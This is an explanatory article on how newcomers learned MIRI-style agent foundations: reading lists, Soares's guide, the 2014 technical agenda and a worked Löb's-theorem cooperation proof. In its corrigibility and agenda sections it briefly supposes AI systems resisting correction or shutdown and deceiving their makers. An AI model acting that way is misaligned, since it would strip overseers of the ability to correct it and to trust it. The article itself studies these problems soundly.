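# How newcomers were taught agent foundations: research guides, reading lists and explanatory sequences

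## What agent foundations is and what a newcomer has to learn

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of how an agent that is part of its own world would ideally reason, make decisions and trust itself. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. Most of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers saw it as groundwork for safe artificial intelligence. They also wrote guides, reading lists and introductions for newcomers.

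Most of the difficulty comes from the agent being part of its own world. Good theories exist for an agent that stands outside the world it studies. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could be generating the observations, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more, and discards each program whose output conflicts with the observations. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent that acts as well as predicts. His agent, AIXI, picks at each step the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. But AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no computer could run it exactly, while the worlds it reasons about are all computable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the agent and its environment as made of different sorts of stuff.

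A real robot has no such advantage. It is smaller than the world it has to model, it runs on the same physics, it may be able to rewrite itself, and its own next decision is part of the world it is trying to predict. Agent foundations seeks a theory for the robot comparable to what Solomonoff and Hutter developed for the agent outside its world.

MIRI's reason for the search concerned machines more capable than people. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, the MIRI researcher Nate Soares wrote that such a machine must pursue its goals reliably, tolerate correction of the mistakes its makers will certainly make, and learn goals that are actually beneficial. He conceded that engineers often build something that works and only later find out why. He thought this imprudent for a system that might become superintelligent, and wanted a theory of general intelligence first. In *Agent Foundations for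 Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the same case to a technical audience and added that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that can find strategies its programmers never imagined. A reader who expects testing to catch the dangerous flaws will find the programme much less urgent.

### The six topics

Soares divided the subject into six topics. Four are about making an AI system reliable: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Corrigibility is about being able to correct the system, and value learning is about giving it good goals.

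Realistic world-models is the study of how an agent inside the world should form hypotheses about it and locate the things it cares about within those hypotheses. Suppose a machine values only diamond, meaning carbon atoms each bonded to four others. It starts with a model of physics in which atoms are basic, then learns that atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons. A program built to recognise carbon in the old model may find none in the new one, and the machine may go looking for "true" carbon.

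Decision theory is the study of which of an agent's available actions is best, given a description of the world, the agent and its preferences. The obvious method, imagining each action and choosing the one with the best outcome, runs into a problem when the agent is a deterministic program. The program will output exactly one action, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what would have happened had it done something else. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so ordinary causal reasoning recommends betrayal. But the copies must choose alike, and both would do better by cooperating.

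Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Soares gives the example of a ball dropped into a closed box, where it passes through a very complicated machine and leaves by one of two chutes. A reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty, which probability theory handles well. A reasoner who has the full blueprint but no time to trace the ball's path is logically uncertain. Standard probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows.

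Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means reasoning with confidence about an agent more capable than oneself, whose exact choices one cannot predict. If one could predict them all, the other agent would not be more capable. A machine that designs its own successor would face this problem. It might try to argue that the successor reasons by the same rules as itself, that those rules are sound, and that the successor is therefore trustworthy. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this argument, because a consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

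An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Researchers worked mainly on one small version of corrigibility, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

Value learning concerns how a machine could learn what people want when people cannot write it down in full. If a machine is given many examples of happy humans labeled "good" and sad humans labeled "bad", the simplest lesson it could draw is that people like smiling, human-shaped objects, and it might then manufacture large numbers of them. So the machine has to notice which questions its examples leave open and ask its operators about them, without spending weeks on irrelevant ones, such as whether people still matter when the wind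 is blowing.

The topics depend on one another. Soares and Fallenstein thought that good accounts of world-models and of what would happen under actions not taken both required a theory of logical uncertainty, and the confidence that Vingean reflection aims at probably requires one too. The topics also differ greatly in how much preparation they require. All six rest on computation, logic and probability. For Vingean reflection, Soares also asked readers to study formal logic and then work through a series of technical papers, but for corrigibility he thought "a paper or two" would do, since the topic was almost brand new.

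### Why the subject is hard to teach

Agent foundations has no standard textbook. Soares could recommend good books on neighbouring subjects, such as set theory and probability, but for the field's own problems he had to send readers to papers, technical reports and blog posts. He wrote that most of the further reports on Vingean reflection "don't explain their motivations well", and he warned that posts on the researchers' forum could be opaque, because the forum existed for people who already shared the background.

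The material is also widely scattered. The reference list on MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page has 51 entries. Of these, 23 are blog posts, forum posts or articles on a wiki called Arbital, and five more are MIRI's own technical reports and drafts. The list also includes a doctoral thesis, a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel and a paper on British monetary policy. Alignment research as a whole (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is similarly scattered. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for such work, compared with 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 23 books. These figures are only a rough guide, because they depend on what the researchers chose to gather and agent foundations is a small part of the total. But a newcomer who relied on journals and bookshops would miss most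 of the field. The introduction to a much later study programme, Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, still describes the field as "highly fragmented across different researchers", and makes piecing the work together part of the student's task.

A good editor could in principle collect scattered results into a textbook, but it is harder to write one when the experts disagree about what the problems are. People in the field call it pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn's history of science and describes a field whose workers do not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards of success. The disagreement shows in the tables of contents. Soares's guide had six topics. Four years later Demski and Garrabrant regrouped the same territory under four headings, one of which, the danger that parts of an agent might work against the whole, had not been a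 topic in Soares's guide. The Moonshot programme has five fundamental problems, and its students must also check that their definitions are biologically plausible, which Soares did not require.

Soares told every beginner to learn the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency rules behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a numerical score, its utility. He added that some researchers expect the field may eventually have to abandon this framework, so beginners have to learn it thoroughly without fully committing to it.

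The field's methods are in dispute too. Altair's post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) tries to say what kind of activity the field is, though he admits at the start that the post's ideas "are not well-communicated". He describes scientists as looking for theories that explain something already observed, and mathematicians as deriving theorems from axioms that need not correspond to anything real. His subject fits neither description, because he wants a true theory of powerful agents and holds that there are no such agents to observe yet. He finds it hard even to think of a relevant experiment.

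An anonymous reader replied with a comment longer than the post itself. The reader had found virtually every attempt on the discussion site LessWrong to explain agent foundations unsatisfying, and suspected that the fault lay with the field because so many different writers had failed in the same way. The reader also rejected the claim that there is nothing to test, arguing that humans are agents of a sort, that existing AI models are cheap to experiment on, and that there is little reason to trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about either. Another commenter, aysja, answered that Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's relativity all began in thought. The first reader replied that scientists accepted such ideas only after checking them against experiment. This reader claims to be an outsider who does not work on AI safety, and one comment cannot settle whether the field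 is worthwhile. The comment is better evidence about teaching, because its mathematically confident author had gone through many of the available explanations and was still not convinced that there was anything to learn.

### The main documents and where to begin

Newcomers were introduced to agent foundations mainly through six documents. The oldest was a course list by Louie Helm, then at MIRI. When MIRI released Soares's research guide, it announced that the guide replaced Helm's list. The technical agenda that Soares wrote with Benya Fallenstein appeared at about the same time. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, followed in 2018. Garrabrant also began a set of exercises on fixed points, inputs that a function leaves unchanged, in November of that year, according to the dates on LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems* page. The full sequence, *Fixed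 Points*, has about thirty exercises. The last document was MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written chiefly for MIRIx, a programme that helps local groups with the basic expenses of working on open problems.

| Document | Date | Author | Form | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course list | Before the 2014 research guide | Louie Helm | Annotated list of university subjects and textbooks | People who hoped to do research for MIRI |
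| Research guide | 2014, with light revisions later | Soares | Textbooks and papers, arranged by topic | Students, and professionals from other fields |
| Technical agenda | 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | Technical report on open problems, with six supporting papers | AI professionals and trained mathematicians |
| Embedded Agency | 2018; paper in 2019; revision in 2020 | Demski and Garrabrant | Drawings, a text version and a paper | Anyone wanting an introduction to the problems |
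| Fixed Point Exercises | November 2018 | Scott Garrabrant | Problem sets | People asking what mathematics to learn |
| Alignment Research Field Guide | By March 2019 | MIRI staff | Advice on doing research and running a group | MIRIx groups and other would-be researchers |

The people who wrote these documents started newcomers off in four different places. Helm and Soares, in the course list and the research guide, put mathematics first and the research problems after it. Soares and Fallenstein, in the technical agenda, put open problems first, choosing ones concrete enough for a capable reader to make progress on immediately. Demski and Garrabrant put plain explanation first, with cartoon characters to show why the problems are problems before much formalism arrives. The MIRI staff behind the field guide put practice with other people first, and advised against thinking of research as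 "study, then contribute". (Soares had a hand in two of these, for two different kinds of reader.)

They disagree on two questions. The first is whether a newcomer can become a contributor by reading alone or also needs a group or a mentor. Soares wrote that the usual ways into MIRI were to attend a workshop and get to know the researchers in person, or to make progress on an open problem independently and send in the result. The second is whether a reading list can keep up while researchers are still reorganizing the field's problems. MIRI promised regular updates when it released the research guide, but by March 2019 a notice at the top said the guide had received only light updates since 2015 and directed visitors to Embedded Agency and the field guide instead.

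## Mathematics first: MIRI's course list and research guide

When Louie Helm first learned of MIRI's goal, he assumed that reaching it was mostly a matter of programming. He later decided that it was "mostly a math problem", because nobody had formalized most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making that a safe machine would depend on. Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, which was online by mid-January 2013, was his answer to people who asked him what to study. ("Friendliness" was MIRI's early word for an AI's being reliably good for people, and a "Friendly AI" is one with that property.)

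Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, explained the claim in a comment below the list. He wrote that most of the open problems were still philosophy, and that the work was to turn them into mathematics and then solve the mathematics. He cited two earlier cases in which informal ideas were made mathematical: von Neumann and Morgenstern turned rational choice into a few axioms, and Claude Shannon turned information into a measurable quantity. MIRI therefore wanted great mathematicians more than great programmers, even for problems that no one had yet stated mathematically. One reader objected to Muehlhauser's prediction that the work would need new "fundamental" mathematics. The reader argued that existing mathematics can express most problems, and that nobody understood these ones well enough to know what they would require. Muehlhauser withdrew the word "fundamental". The same reader still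 thought that mathematicians should do the work, since only a mathematical theory would be accurate enough and other people were unlikely to produce one.

Soares argued in 2014 that even if computers had unlimited (though finite) power and someone already understood general intelligence, nobody would know how to specify a machine that would reliably do good. If he was right, faster hardware and cleverer code would not solve the problem, because people could not yet state it precisely. A beginner would do better to first learn the subjects that might let someone state it.

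Scott Garrabrant later gave a conditional version of this advice. He said that people who want a philosophically solid understanding of anything, built up from its parts, should probably start with mathematics, in which he included theoretical computer science. He also said that people who work in a field without agreed methods should learn broadly and concentrate on foundations. His version is the easiest to accept because he makes no claim about whether the mathematics will make a machine safe.

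### Helm's 22 subjects

Helm and several MIRI interns searched the catalogues of four leading universities for suitable courses, then added online courses and textbooks. They had read nearly all of the textbooks, and many alternatives, but had taken only a few of the online courses. The list below keeps Helm's order and uses UC Berkeley's course numbers. The last column shows where each subject went when Soares replaced the list in November 2014.

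| Subject | Berkeley course | Place in Soares's guide at its release |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | COGSCI C127 | None |
| Heuristics and biases | ECON 119 | None |
| Functional programming | COMPSCI 61A | None |
| Discrete mathematics | MATH 55 | Optional |
| Linear algebra | MATH 110 | Optional |
| Set theory | MATH 135 | Basic |
| Mathematical logic | MATH 125A | Basic |
| Efficient algorithms and intractable problems | COMPSCI 170 | None |
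| Numerical analysis | MATH 128A | None |
| Computability and complexity | COMPSCI 172 | Computability basic, complexity optional |
| Quantum computing | COMPSCI 191 | None |
| Parallel computing | COMPSCI 273 | None |
| Automated program verification | EE 219C | Optional |
| Combinatorics and discrete probability | COMPSCI 174 | Basic, within probability theory |
| Bayesian modeling and inference | STAT 210A | Basic, within probability theory |
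| Probability theory | MATH 218A/B | Basic |
| Machine learning | COMPSCI 189 | None |
| Artificial intelligence | COMPSCI 188 | None |
| Incompleteness and undecidability | MATH 136 | Within the basic logic textbook |
| Metamathematics | MATH 225A/B | In part, through provability logic |
| Model theory | MATH 229 | Two chapters, for work on self-modifying agents |
| Category theory | MATH 245A | Optional |

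Two of the subjects run over two terms, so the list comes to 24 courses, or three academic years of study at four courses a term. Seven of the subjects have course numbers of 200 or above, which Berkeley uses for graduate courses.

Helm gave a short reason for each subject, and many of the reasons lead from one to the next. He compared set theory to learning to read, logic to building words into sentences, and algorithm design to building sentences into paragraphs. He recommended functional programming, a style in which a program computes outputs from inputs without changing anything else, because computers can check such programs for errors more easily. Ten subjects later, the student would use that style for program verification, which means proving that code meets its specification. The course on artificial intelligence comes eighteenth. Helm warned that students would find no general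 method for building intelligence in it and would have to go back to mathematics and develop their own. The remaining four subjects are all branches of logic or abstract mathematics. Helm included Gödel's incompleteness theorems because he expected a self-improving AI to run into them.

Some of these reasons fit poorly with the claim that the problem is mathematical. Helm justified algorithms as a foundation for anyone "programming an entire AI", parallel computing because the first true AIs would probably need a lot of hardware, and numerical analysis because getting the right answer mattered. A person preparing to formalize philosophical problems would use little of this. A reader with a computer science degree who had skipped seven of the listed computing courses wrote that Friendliness research did not yet require more than a cursory knowledge of most of them, and suggested cryptography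 instead. Cryptographers have spent thousands of working years trying to prove systems secure, so their field gives a sense of how far proof can go. Other readers complained that Helm had left out game theory and the study of voting, both of which are relevant to a machine that deals with other agents or combines many people's preferences. Helm mentioned game theory and decision theory only in a closing line of further topics to explore.

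Muehlhauser conceded a larger gap. The practice he and Helm most wanted, turning philosophy into mathematics, belongs to formal epistemology, but they left that field off the list because they had found no standard course or textbook they could strongly recommend. A student who finished all 22 subjects would know a great deal of established mathematics but would have had little practice in what Muehlhauser had described as the chief work.

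Helm also recommended reading outside the courses, including MIRI's own papers, a book on global catastrophes, Hutter's book on AIXI, a philosophical book called *Good and Real*, and two works by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky: the long series of blog essays known as the Sequences and a Harry Potter novel meant to teach clear thinking. The list was partly a recruiting document, and Helm praised the novel because it predictably led readers to think that Friendly AI was important and that they should do something about it.

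At the top of the list, Helm asked anyone who had already studied most of the subjects to write to him or to Malo Bourgon, MIRI's project manager. He told them that they might not feel special in a strong mathematics department, but that MIRI rarely heard from anyone with their background and wanted to talk to them. One reader, who knew mostly the purer mathematics, asked whether that was enough to get in touch and was invited to apply for a summer internship. Another, who already knew most of the mathematics, wrote that the post had moved them significantly towards a career in the research. After Soares replaced the list, a reader asked for a copy of the old version to show Helm's offer to a mathematician friend who feared not being clever enough for interesting problems.

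The best evidence that the list worked is Soares himself, who said it had started him on the path to becoming a MIRI researcher. He publicly reviewed its books, and his experience shaped the guide that replaced it. In his *Book Review* of Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, he made what he called a wild guess that logic, model theory and provability theory mattered more than set theory. He also wrote a *Book Review* of *Computability and Logic*, which was not on Helm's list. Muehlhauser had suggested it as a possible way to learn provability logic, and Soares thought it was wonderfully written but not very useful to him. He included both books in his guide.

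### The guide's textbooks

When a reader asked why so many computing courses had gone, Soares said he thought Helm had chosen subjects that seemed "useful or somewhat relevant" to the research, before MIRI had turned to technical questions. His own rule was to include only what was "directly necessary" for understanding the research MIRI was doing. He dropped functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning, along with Douglas Hofstadter's popular book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He also replaced three books on logic and computation with one logic textbook.

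At its release the guide had four basic subjects, and a later version has seven.

| Basic subject | 2014 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Halmos, *Naive Set Theory* | The same |
| Computability and logic | Boolos and colleagues, *Computability and Logic* | The same, chapters 1–18 |
| Probability theory | Jaynes, *Probability Theory*, chapters 1–4 | The same |
| Probabilistic inference | Koller and Friedman, *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, chapters 3–5 and 9 | Pearl, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, chapters 1–5 |
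| Statistics | None | Wasserman, *All of Statistics* |
| Machine learning | None | Andrew Ng's online course, or *Understanding Machine Learning* for the theory |
| Artificial intelligence | None | Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* |

Probabilistic inference here means working out the likely state of one part of a system from evidence about other parts, using a diagram of which parts influence which. A reader's copy of the shelf on Goodreads, *wint's votes on the list A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, shows a stage between the two versions. Its 19 books include the artificial intelligence textbook and Pearl's, but neither of the later titles on statistics and machine learning.

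Soares applied his rule mostly by cutting. He called Helm's model theory book "rather brutal" and said that MIRI's papers required only its first two chapters or so, which a reader could learn more easily from an introductory logic text. The LessWrong copy of the guide kept Helm's book, while the copy on MIRI's site listed a gentler one by Herbert Enderton. When a reader asked about this, Soares said that Enderton was enough. Another reader proposed Pearl's later book on causality, but Soares declined to make it a prerequisite because it was dense and the chapters he already recommended covered most of what mattered. A third preferred a new book on homotopy type theory, an approach to the foundations of mathematics that draws on topology. Soares agreed that it was exciting but said he had seen it send people down a "rabbit hole".

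He wanted readers to follow the list as loosely as he had followed Helm's. They could read the basics in any order, alternate between the books and the research topics, skip what they knew, and replace a book they disliked. In the later version, Soares recommends studying a single topic in depth after the basics, and he suggests an order for each topic's papers. At least one reader who had earlier tried MIRI's papers and not known where to start said the ordering helped.

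After the topics, Soares listed seven subjects under "Other Tools": discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory, topology, computability and complexity, and program verification. None was necessary for understanding MIRI's research, but he included them because people who know any branch of mathematics very well tend to find uses for it elsewhere. Type theory, for instance, connects computer programs with mathematical proofs. He was more cautious than Helm about program verification, noting that one can prove a program meets its specification and still have trouble checking that the specification describes what people intended.

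The guide's books were not always the easiest introductions. In *Book Review*, a later reader, David, called *Naive Set Theory*, the first title among the basics, a good book but too terse for someone new to set theory. Helm's choices had met a similar complaint. In the comments on his list, one view was that harder books would serve the brightest readers best in the long run, and the reply was that even they would probably learn more by reading easier books first.

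Soares's narrow rule saves a student years compared with Helm's, but it makes the list depend on what MIRI is working on at the time. In 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, on machine learning, and the guide added basic subjects to match, including statistics, which Soares says to study because of that agenda. Helm had recommended machine learning all along, so a student who followed his list would have been better prepared for the new agenda than one who followed the 2014 guide and skipped the subject.

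### The dispute over artificial intelligence textbooks

The longest argument under Soares's post was about the lack of any book on artificial intelligence. The critic was an amateur programmer who was trying to build a general AI in their spare time and described themselves as MIRI's nightmare scenario. They argued that real AI programs always simplify because exact methods take too long to run. In the critic's view, a safety theory is worthless if its guarantees fail under those simplifications, and theorists can't tell whether they will fail without knowing which simplifications programmers make. The critic therefore wanted the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, included among the basics.

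Soares answered with a comparison to chess. In 1950 Shannon described a procedure that would play perfectly if it had enough time. He needed ingenuity and a good knowledge of computing, but not the tricks that programmers of the day used to make games run on their machines. Those tricks mattered later, during the half-century before a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Soares thought MIRI was still at Shannon's stage, looking for an impractical procedure that would at least show what it means for a machine to be safe.

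The critic replied with an example from the textbook itself. A program looking for a route of k steps, with b choices at each step, examines about b^k possibilities if it searches only forward from the start. If it also searches backward from the goal until the two searches meet, it examines about 2b^(k/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is two thousand possibilities instead of a million. The critic said research should likewise proceed from both ends, with theory guiding the choice of practical designs and practical designs guiding the theory. Soares answered that this assumes the goal is known, and MIRI was still trying to find out what it was.

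Another participant, Kaj, sympathized with both sides but objected to the chess story. He pointed out that Shannon knew some concrete things about chess, such as that two players take turns moving pieces on a board. If Shannon had looked for a way to win any game at all, including football and twenty questions, Kaj thought he would probably not have found anything useful. Kaj also imagined MIRI spending years on theories based on utility functions while practical researchers discovered that utility functions were the wrong way to describe decisions. Soares agreed that researchers had to understand computation and logic, but he thought an AI textbook was more like a manual for a 1950s computer than like the rules of chess.

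The comparison is weaker than Soares made it seem, because Shannon worked on the ideal and the practical chess program together in his 1950 paper, much as the critic wanted. He pointed out that an exhaustive search would take impossibly long, and he spent much of the paper on approximate ways to evaluate a position and choose which moves to examine.

The two were also answering different questions. Soares claimed only that nobody needed modern AI techniques to understand MIRI's current papers, which was true of papers about logic and proof. He agreed that knowing those techniques was a net benefit and that other approaches to safety would use them much more, but he had three full-time researchers and could not pursue every approach. The critic was asking whether the papers would ever matter to someone writing code. The answer depended partly on how soon advanced AI would arrive. The critic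 thought dangerous AI could be 5 to 20 years away. Soares's average estimate for general AI was about 50 years, with a range of 5 to 150, although he agreed that MIRI should work to a 20- or 30-year schedule. A student who expects advanced AI sooner has more reason to learn how existing systems work.

Soares said during the argument that he might add the textbook to the optional tools, and it soon reappeared near the bottom of the guide. In the later version, artificial intelligence is one of the seven basics, and Soares explains that, although much of MIRI's work is theoretical, knowledge of the modern field is "important to put this work in context". This reason is milder than the critic's, and it leaves open whether practice should influence the theory. Another LessWrong reader raised the remaining objection, that MIRI's recommended books would take so many years that anyone who worked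 through them all would be committing to know very little about practical AI.

### From a logic textbook to two cooperating programs

The best argument for prerequisites is a result that readers can check once they learn a little logic but must otherwise take on trust. MIRI's work on the prisoner's dilemma includes one. Soares and Fallenstein had used the case of a program playing against an exact copy of itself, where both players must make the same choice. In the harder case, two programs, A and B, can read each other's code but may be written quite differently.

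If two programs, A and B, each decide what to do by running the other, then A runs B, which runs A, and neither ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz and colleagues, avoids this loop by having agents act on what they can prove about each other. In the simplest version, A looks for a proof that B will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and betrays B if there is none. B does the same with the roles reversed.

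The outcome is not obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal both look consistent. If both programs cooperate, each has a proof that the other will, and if both betray, neither has a proof and so neither cooperates. The answer comes from provability logic, for which Soares recommended the first five chapters of George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (and chapters 6 to 9 for the enthusiastic).

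Fix one formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and write □P for the statement that the system can prove P. Three facts about □ do most of the work:

- If the system proves P, it also proves □P, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe.
- The system proves that if "P implies Q" and P are both provable, then Q is provable.
- The system proves that if P is provable, then □P is provable too.

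Löb's theorem then states that if the system proves "□P implies P", it proves P. A consistent system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one would expect a trustworthy system to prove this implication for every P, including false statements, which have no proof. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where P is the statement 0 = 1. Then "□P implies P" amounts to the claim that the system never proves a contradiction, and a system that proved this about itself would also prove 0 = 1.

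The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability, which Gödel showed how to construct. Suppose the system proves "□P implies P", and let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The following steps can then be derived in the system.

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "□S implies P" is provable, because that is what S amounts to. □S is provable too, by the third fact. So P is provable.
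2. By the assumption, if P is provable then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is S itself, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since it has proved S, it can also prove □S, by the first fact. Together with step 2 this yields P.

Let P be the statement that A and B both cooperate. Suppose that P is provable. Then there is a proof that B cooperates, so A cooperates, and there is a proof that A cooperates, so B cooperates. So P is true. This argument uses only the two programs' code and the elementary facts above, so the formal system can prove "□P implies P". By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P. The proofs that A and B search for therefore exist, and both programs cooperate. This rules out the story in which both betray, which required that no such proofs exist.

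The programs are also hard to cheat. A cooperates only when there is a proof that B will, so as long as the proof system proves nothing false, B cannot betray A while A cooperates. One flaw is that A will cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could betray that program without losing anything. Another is that nobody could literally run A, because its search through infinitely many possible proofs would never end if there were no proof to find. Soares notes that the model is still usable, because results from provability logic make it possible to work out what two such agents will do in quadratic time, meaning that the work grows with the square of the problem's size.

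A few chapters of one textbook are enough to follow all of this, and the same theorem is also an obstacle in Vingean reflection, where the aim is for a machine to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. The case for learning mathematics first is therefore good for these topics. It is weaker for corrigibility or value learning, where the early papers used much less logic, and the example does not support the longer parts of Helm's list. It fits well with Soares's advice to learn the basics and then study one topic in depth.

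### Garrabrant's answer and later reading lists

Several years after the guide appeared, Garrabrant tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind its reading list. Besides his general reasons for mathematics and breadth, he said that someone who wants to know how minds work should give a little more attention to subjects about knowledge (logic, probability, information theory, topology), subjects about optimization (machine learning, game theory, calculus, decision theory), and algorithms. He said category theory belonged because it helps a person view the same thing at several levels of abstraction, and that including it makes the advice much the same as learning every field of mathematics. The list also reflected MIRI's best guess at the best textbook on each subject.

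Garrabrant had little to offer on that fourth element because he had "basically" read none of the books, though he believed that Soares had learned much of his mathematics from them. Garrabrant still recommended learning mathematics, but he was a leading MIRI researcher who had reached the front of the field by another route. In a remark that MIRI later added to the guide, he said that the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics had helped him and that later classes had helped much less, which favours breadth over the graduate courses on Helm's list. He also advised learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems, the subject of his exercises.

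He also warned against treating the list as an entrance requirement. He said anyone planning to spend two years learning all the mathematics and then ask MIRI for a job should first talk to someone who worked there. Helm had encouraged something close to this by inviting people to get in touch once they knew most of the material. Garrabrant recommended the books to people who would still want to understand minds if MIRI announced the next day that it was switching to work on global poverty.

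Other people then adapted the lists. RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* turned much the same basics (set theory, computability and logic) into online lessons at successive levels. RAISE published for four months, then stopped to improve the seven levels it had, and hoped to add machine learning later. *Math Upskilling Notes* (Udell, 2022) combined the old MIRI guide with a plan by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which Udell called a "Technical AI Alignment major". The three textbooks Udell wrote up, Halmos on set theory, Axler on linear algebra and Jaynes on probability, are all on MIRI's shelf.

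Vanessa Kosoy also wrote an annotated reading list, but with different mathematics. Her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, studies agents using the theory of machine learning, which covers how much experience a learner needs to do well. Soares's topics led mainly to logic, while Kosoy's *learning theoretic agenda reading list* leads to decisions under uncertainty. It includes the first three chapters of a handbook on Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent whose actions bring rewards and change its situation, partly by chance. It also includes parts of *Bandit Algorithms*, on choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and at least one chapter from each of several books on learning theory. Kosoy lists Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Helm had told students to leave until they had finished most of their courses, with a shorter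 text as an alternative. She also lists chapter 17 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

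## Open problems first: the 2014 technical agenda and its supporting papers

When Soares released his research guide, two readers said they were each about a quarter of the way through a textbook on discrete mathematics, a subject the guide listed as optional. One of them planned to study set theory next, which still left several books before the first of MIRI's own papers. Students who begin with the research problems avoid this wait by picking a topic that interests them, reading an overview paper on it, and learning mathematics when they reach a step they can't follow.

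Starting with open problems gives students a reason to learn each tool. Someone who has seen why a machine would struggle to prove its successor trustworthy already knows what Löb's theorem is for, and can read a logic textbook with that in mind. Students also find out early whether they care about the subject. Soares gave similar advice to people who wanted to contribute quickly, telling them the fastest way was to read the researchers' forum, note which open problems people were working on, and solve one. Below the guide, a physics student who doubted they were as capable as MIRI's researchers asked whether to study the material or take a well-paid job and donate. Another reader suggested studying the two most interesting topics on the list, and not worrying about how skilled everyone else was until the student had an idea to propose.

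Newcomers can start with open problems only if someone has stated those problems clearly enough for them to work on. MIRI tried to do this in late 2014 and 2015 with its technical agenda, six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography.

### How Soares and Fallenstein built the agenda

Soares and Fallenstein arranged the agenda around the same three requirements as the guide. Its main parts, "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs" and "Value Specification", deal with reliability, correction and good goals in turn. They gave reliability the most space because they thought it had the most questions people could already make progress on, though they also called a solution to the value learning problem "vital".

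Each topic in the agenda includes specific problems, stated in a few italic sentences with a reference to a longer discussion. There are 14 technical problems, of which eight concern reliability, three error tolerance and three value specification. A fifteenth, labelled philosophical, is what a person ought to do when uncertain about what they ought to do. For 11 of the 15, the recommended discussion is one of the supporting papers, so a reader can choose a problem and go straight to the paper about it.

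Some of the problems are easy to understand. One is whether anyone can write a utility function for an agent that will switch to different preferences on demand, without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the switch. Others are much harder to understand. Soares and Fallenstein explain the problem of choosing starting probabilities for logical statements by referring to the "complete extensions" of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, without defining the term. A complete extension is a consistent set of statements that includes the axioms and settles every question that the language of arithmetic can express. They wrote for people who would not need the definition. In the guide, Soares told AI professionals and experienced mathematicians to consider skipping the textbooks he listed and starting with the agenda.

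### Why they chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four conditions. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for people to make progress on it immediately. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial but which already had an active research community. It had to be focused on making AI systems safe rather than more capable. Finally, it had to be something that people could not safely hand over to an AI system later. A capable automated engineer could do good work on computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, but if a machine had an incentive to deceive its makers, nobody could trust it to find a way of removing that incentive.

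Soares and Fallenstein argued that to justify confidence in a system, its makers need to know exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular system solves it. The second has to wait until advanced systems exist, but researchers can work on the first at any time. They illustrated the difference with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton. Poe argued that a mere machine could not play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no particular chess move has to follow from the position on the board. Shannon's procedure for perfect chess, which Soares also used as a model for MIRI's work, removed this difficulty by treating the game as a search through a branching tree of possible moves.

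Soares and Fallenstein told people who thought the work premature that early research might turn out to be irrelevant, but that making no preparations was a much larger risk. They also admitted that their topics met the conditions unevenly. Some people thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, and Soares and Fallenstein agreed that progress on them might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. They replied that it would help even more with building safe ones, but they gave no way to check this estimate.

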